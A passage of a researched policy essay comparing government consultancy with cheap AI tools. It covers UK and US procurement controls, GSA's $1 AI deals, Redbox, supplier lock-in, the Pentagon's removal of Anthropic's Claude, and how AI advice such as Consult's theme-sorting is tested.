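### What restrains spending on consultants

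A department that wants a consultant has to find the money and justify spending it. From 2010, British departments needed Cabinet Office approval for consultancy worth £20,000 or more, or lasting at least nine months. The Cabinet Office withdrew this control in 2023 to reduce paperwork. Its remaining controls apply to commercial contracts of any kind above £20 million, as the National Audit Office explains.

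In 2024, a new government told departments to set up their own controls. A department's most senior official must now approve consultancy worth at least £100,000 or lasting at least three months, and a minister must approve it from £600,000 or nine months. Some departments have further requirements. Teams at the Ministry of Defence must show in a business case that they have considered using their own staff. The health department expects at least three firms to bid, and a minister receives a monthly report on approved requests.

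Publicity may also deter departments from hiring consultants they can afford. A contract worth several million pounds can attract attention from journalists and MPs, and ministers have promised to halve total spending on consultants.

These controls must stop some purchases, but they may not reduce total spending. All four datasets the National Audit Office compared show higher spending in 2022-23 than in 2017-18, although the £20,000 control was in force for almost the whole period. Brexit and the pandemic created extra work, so spending might have risen further without the control. The comparison also ends too early to show what happened after the Cabinet Office withdrew it.

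### AI for a dollar

The official thresholds for consultancy are set by cost or length of contract. Cheap AI falls below the cost thresholds, and an agency that buys AI as software may avoid both kinds.

The clearest example comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each. Within about two weeks, it had also agreed prices of $1 for Anthropic's Claude and $0.47 per agency for Google's Gemini. These deals were part of OneGov, a programme that negotiates software prices for the whole government.

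At that price, an agency could give every employee an adviser for less than the cost of a sandwich. It still had to consider security, and GSA tells agencies to define the problem they want AI to solve before they buy. But these checks come before the purchase, and they don't require officials to justify each request for analysis afterwards.

By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders, making AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). That figure measures access rather than use. OpenAI reported just over a million users across federal, state and local government. GSA credits its AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion, but agencies saved that much only if they would otherwise have bought the same tools at a higher price. Many might have bought fewer or none, in which case part of the claimed saving is new demand.

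The first deals came up for renewal in 2026. The table compares the original offers with those in *Buy SI*, GSA's price list for AI tools, as of 25 November.

| Product | Price in August 2025 | Price in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off metered use until December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | 40% off metered use until January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |

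Under metered use, agencies pay by the token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes. The new ChatGPT agreement has no access fee or minimum order, so an agency that doesn't use it pays nothing. But two other AI companies, Perplexity and xAI, still offer tools for $0.25 and $0.42 per agency until March 2027.

Metered pricing restores some of the restraint that the $1 deals removed. GSA now warns that usage costs can grow quickly and advises agencies to set limits and review how much they use. But the bill goes to the agency, and the official who asks the question may never see it. Each answer is still far cheaper than a consultant's report, so an AI budget will probably buy much more advice than the same budget for consultants.

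### Whether the prices can last

A dollar was clearly an introductory price. Built In's *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* argues that unprofitable AI companies may care more about gaining a foothold in federal agencies than about this year's revenue. Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement expert at George Washington University, argued in a research paper quoted by FedScoop that the true costs come later, including the cost of leaving a supplier. For this reason, American procurement rules warn agencies about suppliers whose initial price is below cost.

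When the deals began, Nicolas Chaillan, the head of a competing AI company, Ask Sage, made a similar complaint. Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) reports that he filed protests alleging that the agreements broke pricing rules and avoided competition. He had an obvious commercial interest in stopping them, but GSA officials also expected prices to rise, and two of the three best-known deals have since moved to charging by use.

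This doesn't mean vendors are still selling below cost. A company can make a profit on each answer and a loss overall if it spends heavily on developing its next model. If the cost of running a model of a given quality falls, a price that loses money today could also become profitable. Competition limits price increases too, since GSA offers several rival products. And a vendor planning a sharp increase would have little reason to promise a discount for more than two years, as OpenAI has done. That promise only partly protects agencies, because the discount is a percentage off OpenAI's ordinary price, and they would pay more if that price rose.

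Outsiders can't settle the argument without knowing what each answer costs the vendor. Who is right matters a great deal to an agency's budget, but less to the demand for advice. The UK's Consult tool sorted more than 50,000 public responses for £240, according to Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far*. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* puts the usual cost at up to £100,000 per consultation, often for outside consultants. Even at ten times its current price, the AI would be much cheaper.

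### How Redbox lost to bundled software

Cheap vendor tools can replace a government's own software as well as its consultants. British ministers launched Redbox and several other AI tools in January 2025, partly to cut spending on consultants, according to the UK government's *Shake up of tech and AI usage across NHS*. A team in the technology department (DSIT) built Redbox without an outside supplier, and officials could choose which language model it used, according to the tool's public record, *Redbox*.

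*Building better government*, the Redbox team's page about its work, records over 6,000 users, 150,000 chats and 1.3 million messages. That is about 25 chats per user. Many of these chats were probably about routine matters such as emails, so 25 of them are not equivalent to 25 consultancy reports. But they show how often people will consult an adviser when they don't have to ask anyone for money.

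Redbox was popular, but Neowin reports that the government stopped developing it because similar tools came with Microsoft packages that departments had already bought. Departments had paid for the Microsoft tools as part of those packages, but using them seemed to cost nothing extra. The team announced the closure in October 2025, according to its *Insights* page, and retired the code that December.

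The UK government later closed other tools it had built. The minister Ian Murray told MPs in a letter that newer, widely available platforms had superseded several of them, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). The closures included Parlex, a tool for searching parliamentary debates that had reached the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office only in November 2025. The US Air Force also closed its own chatbot after the Pentagon introduced one for the whole department, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* reports.

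Closing Redbox was reasonable if it did the same job as software that departments already had, because the public money spent on a second general-purpose chatbot could pay for something more useful. But bundling may make the cost comparison unfair. The salaries of Redbox's engineers are easy to see, while the part of a software package's price that pays for its AI is not, and that part could rise at the next renewal.

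One version of Redbox survived, at the Department for Business and Trade. The department got its copy running within a month in 2024, with help from the original team, and then adapted it to its own work. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes specialised tools for checking advice to ministers and finding information about companies. Dennen and Chernbumroong work on the product, so they are not neutral judges of it. Still, it makes sense that a government tool would last longer where it does something a bundled chatbot does not.

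### When reading time becomes the limit

When advice is expensive, a department usually runs out of money before it runs out of time to read the advice. A low price can reverse this, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a department buys 40 consultancy reports a year at £250,000 each, and its officials spend a total of six working days reading and discussing each one. The reports cost £10 million and take 240 days of officials' time, roughly one person's working year. The department then becomes able to buy AI reports at £50 each, and officials ask for 4,000. The total cost falls to £200,000, but reading and discussing the reports as carefully as before would take 24,000 days, or more than 100 people working full-time for a year.

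If a day of an official's time costs £300, the full costs are as follows.

| | 40 consultancy reports | 4,000 AI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the reports | £10,000,000 | £200,000 |
| Days of reading | 240 | 24,000 |
| Cost of reading | £72,000 | £7,200,000 |
| Total cost | £10,072,000 | £7,400,000 |
| Total cost per report | £251,800 | £1,850 |

The price per report has fallen by a factor of 5,000, but the full cost, including the cost of reading it, has fallen by a factor of only about 136. Reading's share of the full cost has risen from less than 1% for the consultancy reports to about 97% for the AI reports. If the department still has only 240 days for reading, its staff can spend about 27 minutes on each AI report.

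The department could hire more readers with the £9.8 million it saves on the price of the reports, which in this example would pay for more than 32,000 days of staff time. So staff attention becomes the limit only if the department keeps the money, spends it on something else or can't find people with the right knowledge. That is more likely if a government cuts its staff while introducing AI, as Canada plans to do.

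The example probably exaggerates, because officials would not spend six days on every AI report. They might read summaries of most and study only a few, which would be sensible if they had some way to pick the important ones out of 4,000. They could ask another AI system to choose, which would save time but give them a second system to check. The hundredfold rise in requests is also invented, and a department that replaced its 40 consultancy reports with 40 AI reports would have enough time to read them.

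On a small scale, the real Consult project shows the same shift in costs towards checking. Its £240 analysis took about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking it. This was still much better value than sorting the responses by hand.

A lack of money stops an official from ordering a report, while a lack of reading time matters after the report arrives, when a tired official skims it and passes it on. Usage limits like those GSA recommends would control spending, but an agency could stay well within them and still produce far more text than anyone could read properly.

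### Advice where there was none

Often the alternative to AI advice is no advice at all. Few departments would pay a consultancy £250,000 for help with a small grant scheme or a minor change to a form. AI advice on such work might be better than none, even if it is worse than a consultant's.

The invented example illustrates how large this gain could be. Ignoring the cost of acting on the advice, a consultancy report is worth buying only if it improves a decision by more than £251,800 on average. For an AI report, the threshold is £1,850, even if officials spend six days on it. If advice would improve a decision by an amount between those two figures, a consultant is too expensive but AI is worthwhile. There may be thousands of such decisions, which officials have made without help because of high prices.

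The trade department's tool for checking advice to ministers fits this description. A policy adviser there called it "an independent pair of eyes" and valued how it challenged weak arguments. Hiring a consultancy to check every submission would make no sense, so the tool replaces no outside advice, and its output takes little time to read. Cheap access can also help an agency learn what is useful before it spends much. Geoffrey Sage, a procurement official at NASA, said the OneGov deals had been "tremendous" for proving the value of AI.

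This argument assumes that the advice improves decisions on average, and the hospital study is a reason not to take that for granted. It also assumes that the official would otherwise have had no help. If she would have asked an experienced colleague or spent an afternoon working through the problem herself, the AI is replacing the colleague's advice or her own thinking.

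## Lock-in and the cost of changing supplier

An AI system that costs almost nothing to buy can still be expensive to replace, because officials build their work around it. Critics have long said that consultancies cause this kind of lock-in. In 2026, the US Defense Department ordered its staff and contractors to stop using one company's AI products, which provided a test of whether AI causes it too.

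### Why it is hard to leave a consultancy

A firm that has spent a year reorganising a ministry knows which of the ministry's databases contain conflicting records, why the last reform failed and which officials get things done. Some of that knowledge goes into reports that the ministry keeps, but much of it stays in the consultants' heads. When the next job comes up, the firm can start at once, while a rival would charge for several months of learning how the ministry works. An official may therefore have good reason to give the firm a follow-on contract even if its first job was mediocre.

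Teams that mix consultants and civil servants make a government more dependent on the firm. If a consultant runs the monthly forecast alongside civil servants, they can ask her how it works, so nobody writes it down. This becomes a problem when she leaves. The UK's *Consultancy Playbook* tells officials to plan for passing knowledge on to their own staff. But a handover comes at the end of a project, when the budget is nearly gone, and the firm gains little by making itself easy to replace.

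The economist Oliver Williamson explained lock-in in general terms in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). Some investments are worth little outside one relationship. A consultant can use her knowledge of accounting with any client, but her knowledge of one ministry's pension records is of little use elsewhere. The ministry can choose among many bidders at first, but once a supplier has built up this kind of knowledge, the ministry has few real alternatives, because any other firm would have to start again. Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation". It ties the supplier too, because the firm would lose what it had spent on learning about the ministry if the relationship ended.

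An invented example shows how much power this can give a supplier. Suppose a department has spent £1 million fitting a system to its work, and would have to spend £700,000 of that again with a rival. Leaving saves money only if:

**yearly saving with the rival × years of use > cost of redoing the work**

If the department expects to use the system for four more years, the rival must save it more than £175,000 a year to make switching worthwhile. The present supplier can therefore charge up to that much more each year than the rival and keep the customer. If the department needs the system for only one more year, the supplier can charge up to £700,000 more.

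This explanation of lock-in is convincing, but the effect is hard to measure. The studies of English hospitals recorded how much each trust spent on consultants, not whether it kept hiring the same firm. A long run of contracts with one firm could also mean that the firm did good work, not that the client was locked in. The case for expecting lock-in with AI therefore rests mainly on the explanation rather than on measurements, and whether the explanation applies depends on which part of an AI system a department has to replace.

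### What a department has to replace

A working AI system has several layers, and some are much easier to change than others.

| Layer | What it includes | What a change of supplier involves |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The program that produces the answers | Quick to replace if a rival model is good enough |
| Integrations | Links to other software, standing instructions (prompts), automated series of tasks (workflows) and agents | Some links survive, but engineers must retest the prompts and may have to rebuild the rest |
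| Data | The department's documents, and the chat histories, search indexes and extra training that build up around them | Documents move easily; the rest may not |
| Security approvals | Permission to run the system on a particular network | The replacement usually needs its own approval |
| Staff habits | Knowing which requests work and which mistakes to expect | Staff have to learn a new system's habits |

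In Williamson's terms, the model is the least specific layer. Its training text has little to do with any one department, and a rival's model can use the same files. AI has an advantage over consultancy here. Consultants take their knowledge of the department with them when they leave, but much of the information an AI system needs about the department is written down in documents, prompts and code. The department can pass these to the next supplier if it owns them and has access to them.

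The other layers can also lock a government in. A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, and an agent may depend on features that only one vendor offers. Security approval can be the slowest layer to change, and it has no close equivalent in consultancy, where a new firm can often send people who already have clearance.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Military users accessed its model, Claude, through Palantir, a defence software company. Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. By February 2026, the military could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on unclassified systems, but Claude was the only model on its classified ones, according to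 Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department that its AI contracts must permit "any lawful use". According to *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, a summary by the law firm Taft, the Pentagon's position was that it must be free to use whatever it buys for any lawful purpose under its own policies, without letting a vendor decide what was acceptable mission by mission.

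Anthropic refused to drop the two prohibitions. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless said the Pentagon had the right to choose its contractors and offered to help with a smooth transition. The dispute was partly about how far a vendor's rules may shape what a government does, but the Pentagon's dependence on one vendor made it more urgent.

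Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has described when he noticed its dependence on Anthropic. After the US raid that captured Venezuela's president in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. Michael wondered what would happen if the software failed or refused a request during the next fight. The leadership then realised, he said, that it was "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". He said this on a podcast a week after the break with Anthropic, when he had strong reason to present the dependence as intolerable (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

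Michael also said that Anthropic had become deeply embedded because it supplied "forward-deployed engineers", a vendor's own staff who work alongside the customer, while its rivals had pursued such customers less aggressively. These engineers resemble the consultants in a blended team. A vendor can therefore create lock-in through its staff even when its model is easy to replace.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*, 2026). Hegseth made the formal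 determination on 3 March. The Pentagon had six months to phase Claude out.

### Removing Claude

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". Replacing what had been built around them was harder. Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, used prompts and workflows that engineers had built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. According to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026), one person familiar with the work said Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of its software.

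Approval was expected to take even longer. Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, told reporters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months (Air Force Times, March 2026). Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026) reported that, before the ban, sources expected the military to need three months or longer to regain access to a tool that powerful on classified networks. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there takes many months.

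Some staff tried to avoid switching. A Pentagon technologist said some colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. Others disliked losing the agents they had made to search large amounts of data, and some went back to searching by hand in Excel. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to delay, hoping that Anthropic and the government would reach an agreement.

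Some of this reluctance came from users preferring Claude, which isn't evidence of lock-in. One contractor told Air Force Times that Claude was the best model and that Grok gave inconsistent answers. The lost agents and the months of recertification are better evidence of lock-in, since the Pentagon would have faced both even if the new model had been just as good.

Kahn, who studies automation bias, also warned that after a change of model, people may keep checking for Claude's mistakes and miss the new model's. Every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people who have used one for months learn where to look for them. A department could therefore complete its move on schedule and still get worse work for a while.

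*Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, allowed exemptions for critical national security work where "no viable alternative exists". Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected a flurry of requests. Having no viable alternative is close to a definition of lock-in, so the number of exemptions would be a better measure of lock-in than the number of complaints.

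The deadline then moved twice, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

| Starting point | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | Six months | 27 August |
| Davies's first memo, 6 March | 180 days | 2 September |
| Davies's second memo, 2 April | 180 days | 29 September |

The overrun of about a month is weak evidence that the work was difficult, because some of the time went on passing instructions down the hierarchy before anyone worked on the software. Davies issued a nearly identical memo in April, which restarted the 180 days. The Air Force then took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long.

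Contractors also had trouble finding out where they used Claude. Software companies build on each other's products, so a firm can depend on Anthropic without having bought anything from it. The Air Force's research laboratory gave its contractors until 1 August to report every use of Claude and until 1 September to remove it.

On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the move was complete, that the rest was on track for the end of the month, and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven, which had looked like the hardest system to change in March, therefore took about six months at most, and probably less. Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 months was far too long for most of the Pentagon's classified AI work, although it may hold for some of the remaining 10%.

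Michael had an interest in calling the move a success, and he did not say whether his 90% referred to systems, users or tasks. He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. Another official, who pays for Claude at home, said he could do in 20 minutes with it what took four hours on government systems. He attributed the difference to restrictions on the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, where he could not build agents or connect the AI to his inbox, so his comparison does not show that the replacement models are worse.

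### The courts disagree

Anthropic challenged its designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims, Popular AI reports. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She struck down the designation under one of the laws, along with Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company. But she left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

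On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law, a 2018 act on government supply-chain security. The majority thought it reasonable to treat Anthropic as a risk after the company refused to allow the two uses, and it rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials argued in a supporting brief that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (2026).

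As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither ruling gives Anthropic a right to the Pentagon's business, so the military's own move to other models could stand whoever wins. The contractors have more at stake, because some may have spent money removing software that a court later rules they could have kept. The litigation also gave people who expected the order to be overturned a reason to delay, since waiting could save them the cost of replacing a system.

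### What the episode measures

The Pentagon needed about seven months to leave a supplier that had been on its classified networks for just over a year. Most public bodies would face different conditions, several of which would make leaving harder.

Time is the most obvious factor that makes changing supplier harder, because workflows accumulate and the people who built the early ones move on. Kahn described the Pentagon's Claude as more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an agent that carried out tasks by itself. A benefits agency that had let AI agents process claims for ten years would have far more to rebuild if it switched.

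The Pentagon also had unusual power over its suppliers. It could order contractors to search their own systems, and its staff obeyed partly because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". Rivals were eager to take Anthropic's place and moved quickly, which a small agency could not count on. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the designation, and xAI also joined. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by 31 August ChatGPT and Grok had joined Gemini on the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal.

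Other conditions made the move harder than usual. Few public bodies run AI on classified networks or use it during a war, as the Pentagon was doing in Iran. A town hall that uses AI to summarise planning objections could probably try a new model in an afternoon. Other governments could therefore take more or less than seven months. But the Pentagon's move does show that a determined buyer with other suppliers and plenty of money can leave an AI supplier that its own staff considered the best available.

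The cost of the move matters as much as the time it took, but nobody has published a full figure. A locked-in customer can still leave. In the invented example, a department could always leave by paying £700,000, and the supplier had power because the department preferred not to. The Pentagon's leaders were willing to pay almost anything to leave, so their decision is weak evidence of what an ordinary finance director would do after a 20% price rise.

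A buyer that changes supplier to escape one set of conditions may find similar ones at the next. When the Pentagon changed supplier, OpenAI first accepted its demand for flexibility but added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff, according to Scientific American.

### When the supplier disappears overnight

The Pentagon chose to leave and gave itself six months. Customers of AI companies can also lose a system without choosing to or having time to prepare. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers. Foreign governments also lost access, and New Zealand's cyber security agency was among those affected. Access later returned.

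Consultancy offers few precedents for a supplier disappearing from every government at once. A firm can resign or go bankrupt, but its clients keep its past reports and can sometimes hire the same people through another firm. The collapse of an outsourcing company that runs a public service is a closer precedent, but it usually affects only that company's customers in one country.

With six months' notice that a supplier is withdrawing, a department mainly has to rebuild. If the supplier withdraws suddenly, the department also loses whatever work it cannot do in the meantime, so it needs to plan for that gap in advance. A policy team can wait a week for a summary, but a cyber security agency must keep defending against attacks while it tests another model. Even an agency that can easily afford to change supplier may be unable to cope with the first few days.

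When the Washington appeals court ruled for the Pentagon, its majority was worried about this kind of danger, with AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. But according to Judge Lin's opinion, Anthropic's limits were contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing once Claude was in place, and it could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. A vendor can cut off a model that customers reach over the internet much more easily than one that runs inside a customer's own network. The withdrawal in June also followed a government order, and a foreign agency would have been exposed to that order even if it trusted the vendor completely.

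### Too few suppliers

A department can leave a supplier only if another one can do the work. UK councils describe the market they buy from as concentrated, which puts them in a weaker position than the Pentagon. A council has a small budget and few engineers, and it can't make four of the world's largest AI developers compete for its business.

Councils may also get their AI and the software around it from the same company. The model is the cheapest layer to replace on its own, but if it comes as an assistant inside a council's case-management system, choosing a different assistant could mean moving every case record as well, which is among the most expensive changes to make. The UK government's own Redbox lost out to AI that came with Microsoft packages, and Microsoft was well ahead of any other vendor on Canada's register.

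A long list of suppliers can also hide concentration. Ten companies may sell different assistants that all run on the same model. If that model becomes unavailable, a council that bought from three of them to spread its risk loses all three at once. The Pentagon's contractors had similar difficulty working out which of their products relied on Anthropic.

### Buying from several vendors

The Pentagon now uses several models. Michael said in September that relying on one would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the best model changes every month and the Pentagon might have been stuck with one that fell behind.

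The Pentagon already had four AI vendors in February, but it could not use three of them on its classified networks because their models lacked approval to run there. Approval and testing are slow, so a second supplier protects a department only if its system already has the necessary approvals and someone has tested the important workflows on it.

That preparation costs money even if the department never changes supplier. In the earlier example, suppose that spending £150,000 to keep prompts and workflows easy to transfer would cut the cost of leaving from £700,000 to £200,000. The department would be £350,000 better off if it left and £150,000 worse off if it stayed. On these numbers alone, the preparation is worthwhile if the chance of leaving is above 30%. A lower chance would be enough if an interruption would be costly, or if the supplier offered a better price to a customer who could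 leave. The preparation probably isn't worthwhile for an AI tool that tidies up minutes.

Buying from several vendors also gives less protection when one event can affect them all. If a government outside the United States bought from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all three suppliers would be subject to US export controls.

### Running an open-weight model

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Once a government has a copy, the developer cannot switch it off or raise its price, and an export order cannot take it away. This is the best protection against what happened in June. But the government has to pay for the computers and the people to run them, and its copy does not improve as newer models do.

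Open weights do much less to reduce the other layers of lock-in, because engineers still build workflows around the model and staff get used to it. In a report of 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models so widely that removing them later would take years. The chairs called the trend a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Record describes the report in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*.

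The chairs' estimate is a warning in support of a policy, not a measurement, and it seems long compared with the Pentagon's seven months. But the Pentagon could give orders to its own staff and contractors, while the chairs were worried about a whole economy. Anthropic also knows who its customers are, whereas nobody has a complete list of who has downloaded an open model, altered it and put it inside another product. Openness therefore makes a model harder for a government to remove, even though it also stops the developer from taking the model away.

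An open model is most useful to a public body as a backup. A cyber security agency could keep one installed and tested for tasks that cannot wait, even if it normally used a better commercial model. The backup does not have to be as good as the commercial model, as long as it is much better than having nothing.

### Writing the exit into the contract

Exit clauses are a familiar remedy for lock-in among consultancy buyers. They can require the firm to provide a written handover and spend a period training its successors. A similar clause for AI would give the department ownership of its prompts, workflows and records, in a form that other systems can read, and require the vendor to give notice before it withdraws or changes a model. It might also require the vendor to keep the old system running while the department tests a new one.

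Williamson's argument implies that a department should ask for all this before signing, while several vendors still want the contract. If it waits until it is unhappy, it has to negotiate with a company it cannot easily leave. A very low introductory price makes waiting tempting, because few people read the exit terms of a one-dollar contract.

However well drafted, a clause could not have made Anthropic keep Fable 5 running in June against a government order, and it cannot give a department back the staff who used to do the work. It may also be useless in practice if the exported files are in a format that nobody can open or the prompts depend on a feature that no other supplier offers. A simple test would be for a department to switch off its main AI system for a day each year, run the important tasks on the alternative and write down what breaks.

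## Whether the advice can be checked

A department that can afford to change supplier still needs to know whether the advice it gets is good. This is hard to judge with consultants, even years later. An AI system is easier to test because officials can ask it the same question a thousand times, but such tests suit some kinds of work much better than others.

### Why consultants' advice is hard to judge

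In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described what economists call credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after using them. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so he never learns whether he needed the operation. The seller often both diagnoses the problem and supplies the cure, which makes it tempting to sell more than the buyer needs.

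Advice on reorganising a ministry is also a credence good. If the ministry follows the advice and its costs fall by 5%, nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. A surgeon's results can at least be compared with those of thousands of similar operations, but a ministry may reorganise once in ten years, under a particular minister and budget. The studies of English hospitals partly avoided this problem by comparing many trusts, but their findings concern spending on consultants in general, so a hospital can't use them to judge whether one report was right.

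Neither the firm nor the official who chose it gains much from checking the advice more closely. A bad evaluation would damage the reputation the firm relies on to win its next job. An official who found fault with the advice would be criticising her own decision, and she may have moved to another post by the time the results are clear.

The National Audit Office found that the British government collects data on what it spends on consultants but not on how it uses them. Departments therefore can't see which skills they lack and repeatedly hire consultants to supply. Under official guidance, departments should review projects afterwards, including the consultants' part. But people involved told the auditors that officials often leave learning until the end of a job, when everyone is busy with the next problem, and then shorten it or skip it. Without data on use, the government can't say how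 often these reviews take place. In December 2021 it launched a platform for sharing consultants' work between departments, but closed it just over a year later.

When departments do measure results, the figures can mislead. The Ministry of Defence told the auditors that one consultancy job had a return of 70 to 1 and that another had identified savings of £532 million. Both figures count gains that the work identified, but identified savings don't save any money until someone makes the cuts. The European Court of Auditors examined 20 of the European Commission's consultancy contracts and found arrangements for checking what the firms delivered. Those checks help officials decide whether to pay, but a report can meet every term of its contract and still give bad advice.

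### Asking the same question a thousand times

Officials can put each question to an AI system in a new session, so that its earlier answers don't affect later ones, whereas a consultant remembers what she said the first time. They can change one detail at a time, such as a claimant's nationality, and see whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. They can also run the same questions on an old version and its replacement, and keep a log of every request and reply.

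Estimating an adviser's error rate accurately takes many tests. If an adviser is wrong in 10% of cases, a department that checks 40 reports would typically get an estimate somewhere between 1% and 19%, which is too wide a range to be much use. With 1,000 test questions, the range narrows to about 8% to 12%, but no department buys 1,000 comparable consultancy reports.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes building these tests into American law. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system's purpose, tests and versions, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. Because an agency could reuse one evaluation across many decisions, the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

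Officials may leave an AI system largely unchecked even when they could test it. The Home Office uses AI to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that departmental experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July 2026, and that the Home Office would not release the instructions given to the model. The group campaigns to ban AI from immigration decisions, but its report draws on ministers' letters and answers to freedom of information requests.

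Even a few hundred checks can show that a tool does worse than its pilot suggested. In the Home Office's pilot, 9% of summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that after the launch, 45 of the 203 summaries the department checked (22%) failed. If those 203 were a random sample, the true rate was probably between 17% and 28%. The department may have marked the two sets differently, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. Such checks don't help a claimant, though, if their faulty summary is among the 99.7% that the experts never read.

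### How well Consult sorts responses

Britain's Consult tool has been tested far more thoroughly. It reads all the responses to a public consultation and proposes a list of themes, which policy officials edit. A language model then assigns each response to one or more themes. The Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, has published evaluations that compare the tool's choices with those of human reviewers.

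The main measure is the F1 score. Suppose a reviewer thinks that a response raises themes A and C, and Consult ticks only A. Everything Consult ticked was right, so its *precision* is 1. It found one of the two themes, so its *recall* is 0.5. The score combines them:

**F1 = 2 ÷ (1/precision + 1/recall) = 2 ÷ (1 + 2) = 0.67**

The evaluators average this across responses, and a perfect match on every one would score 1. The table gives the results of three evaluations from 2025.

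| Consultation | Consult compared with reviewers | Reviewers compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish Government, cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Independent Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82 (two groups) | 0.74 |
| Department for Work and Pensions, disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The Scottish figure comes from *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025). In an earlier test of Consult, two reviewers scored 0.81 against each other. People often disagree about what a response means, so even a good human analyst would score well below 1.

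Policymakers usually care more about which themes are most common than about exact counts. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) found that, on the benefits consultation, replacing Consult's choices with reviewers' moved themes by an average of half a place in the ranking. It also found almost no difference between scores for people with a disability (0.819) and those without (0.815). Consult therefore seems good at showing roughly what the public said and how often.

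### What the score leaves out

The claim that Consult agrees with people more closely than they agree with each other is weaker than it looks, because reviewers in the Scottish and benefits evaluations saw Consult's choices on screen and then corrected them. Some may have accepted a doubtful choice because it was already ticked.

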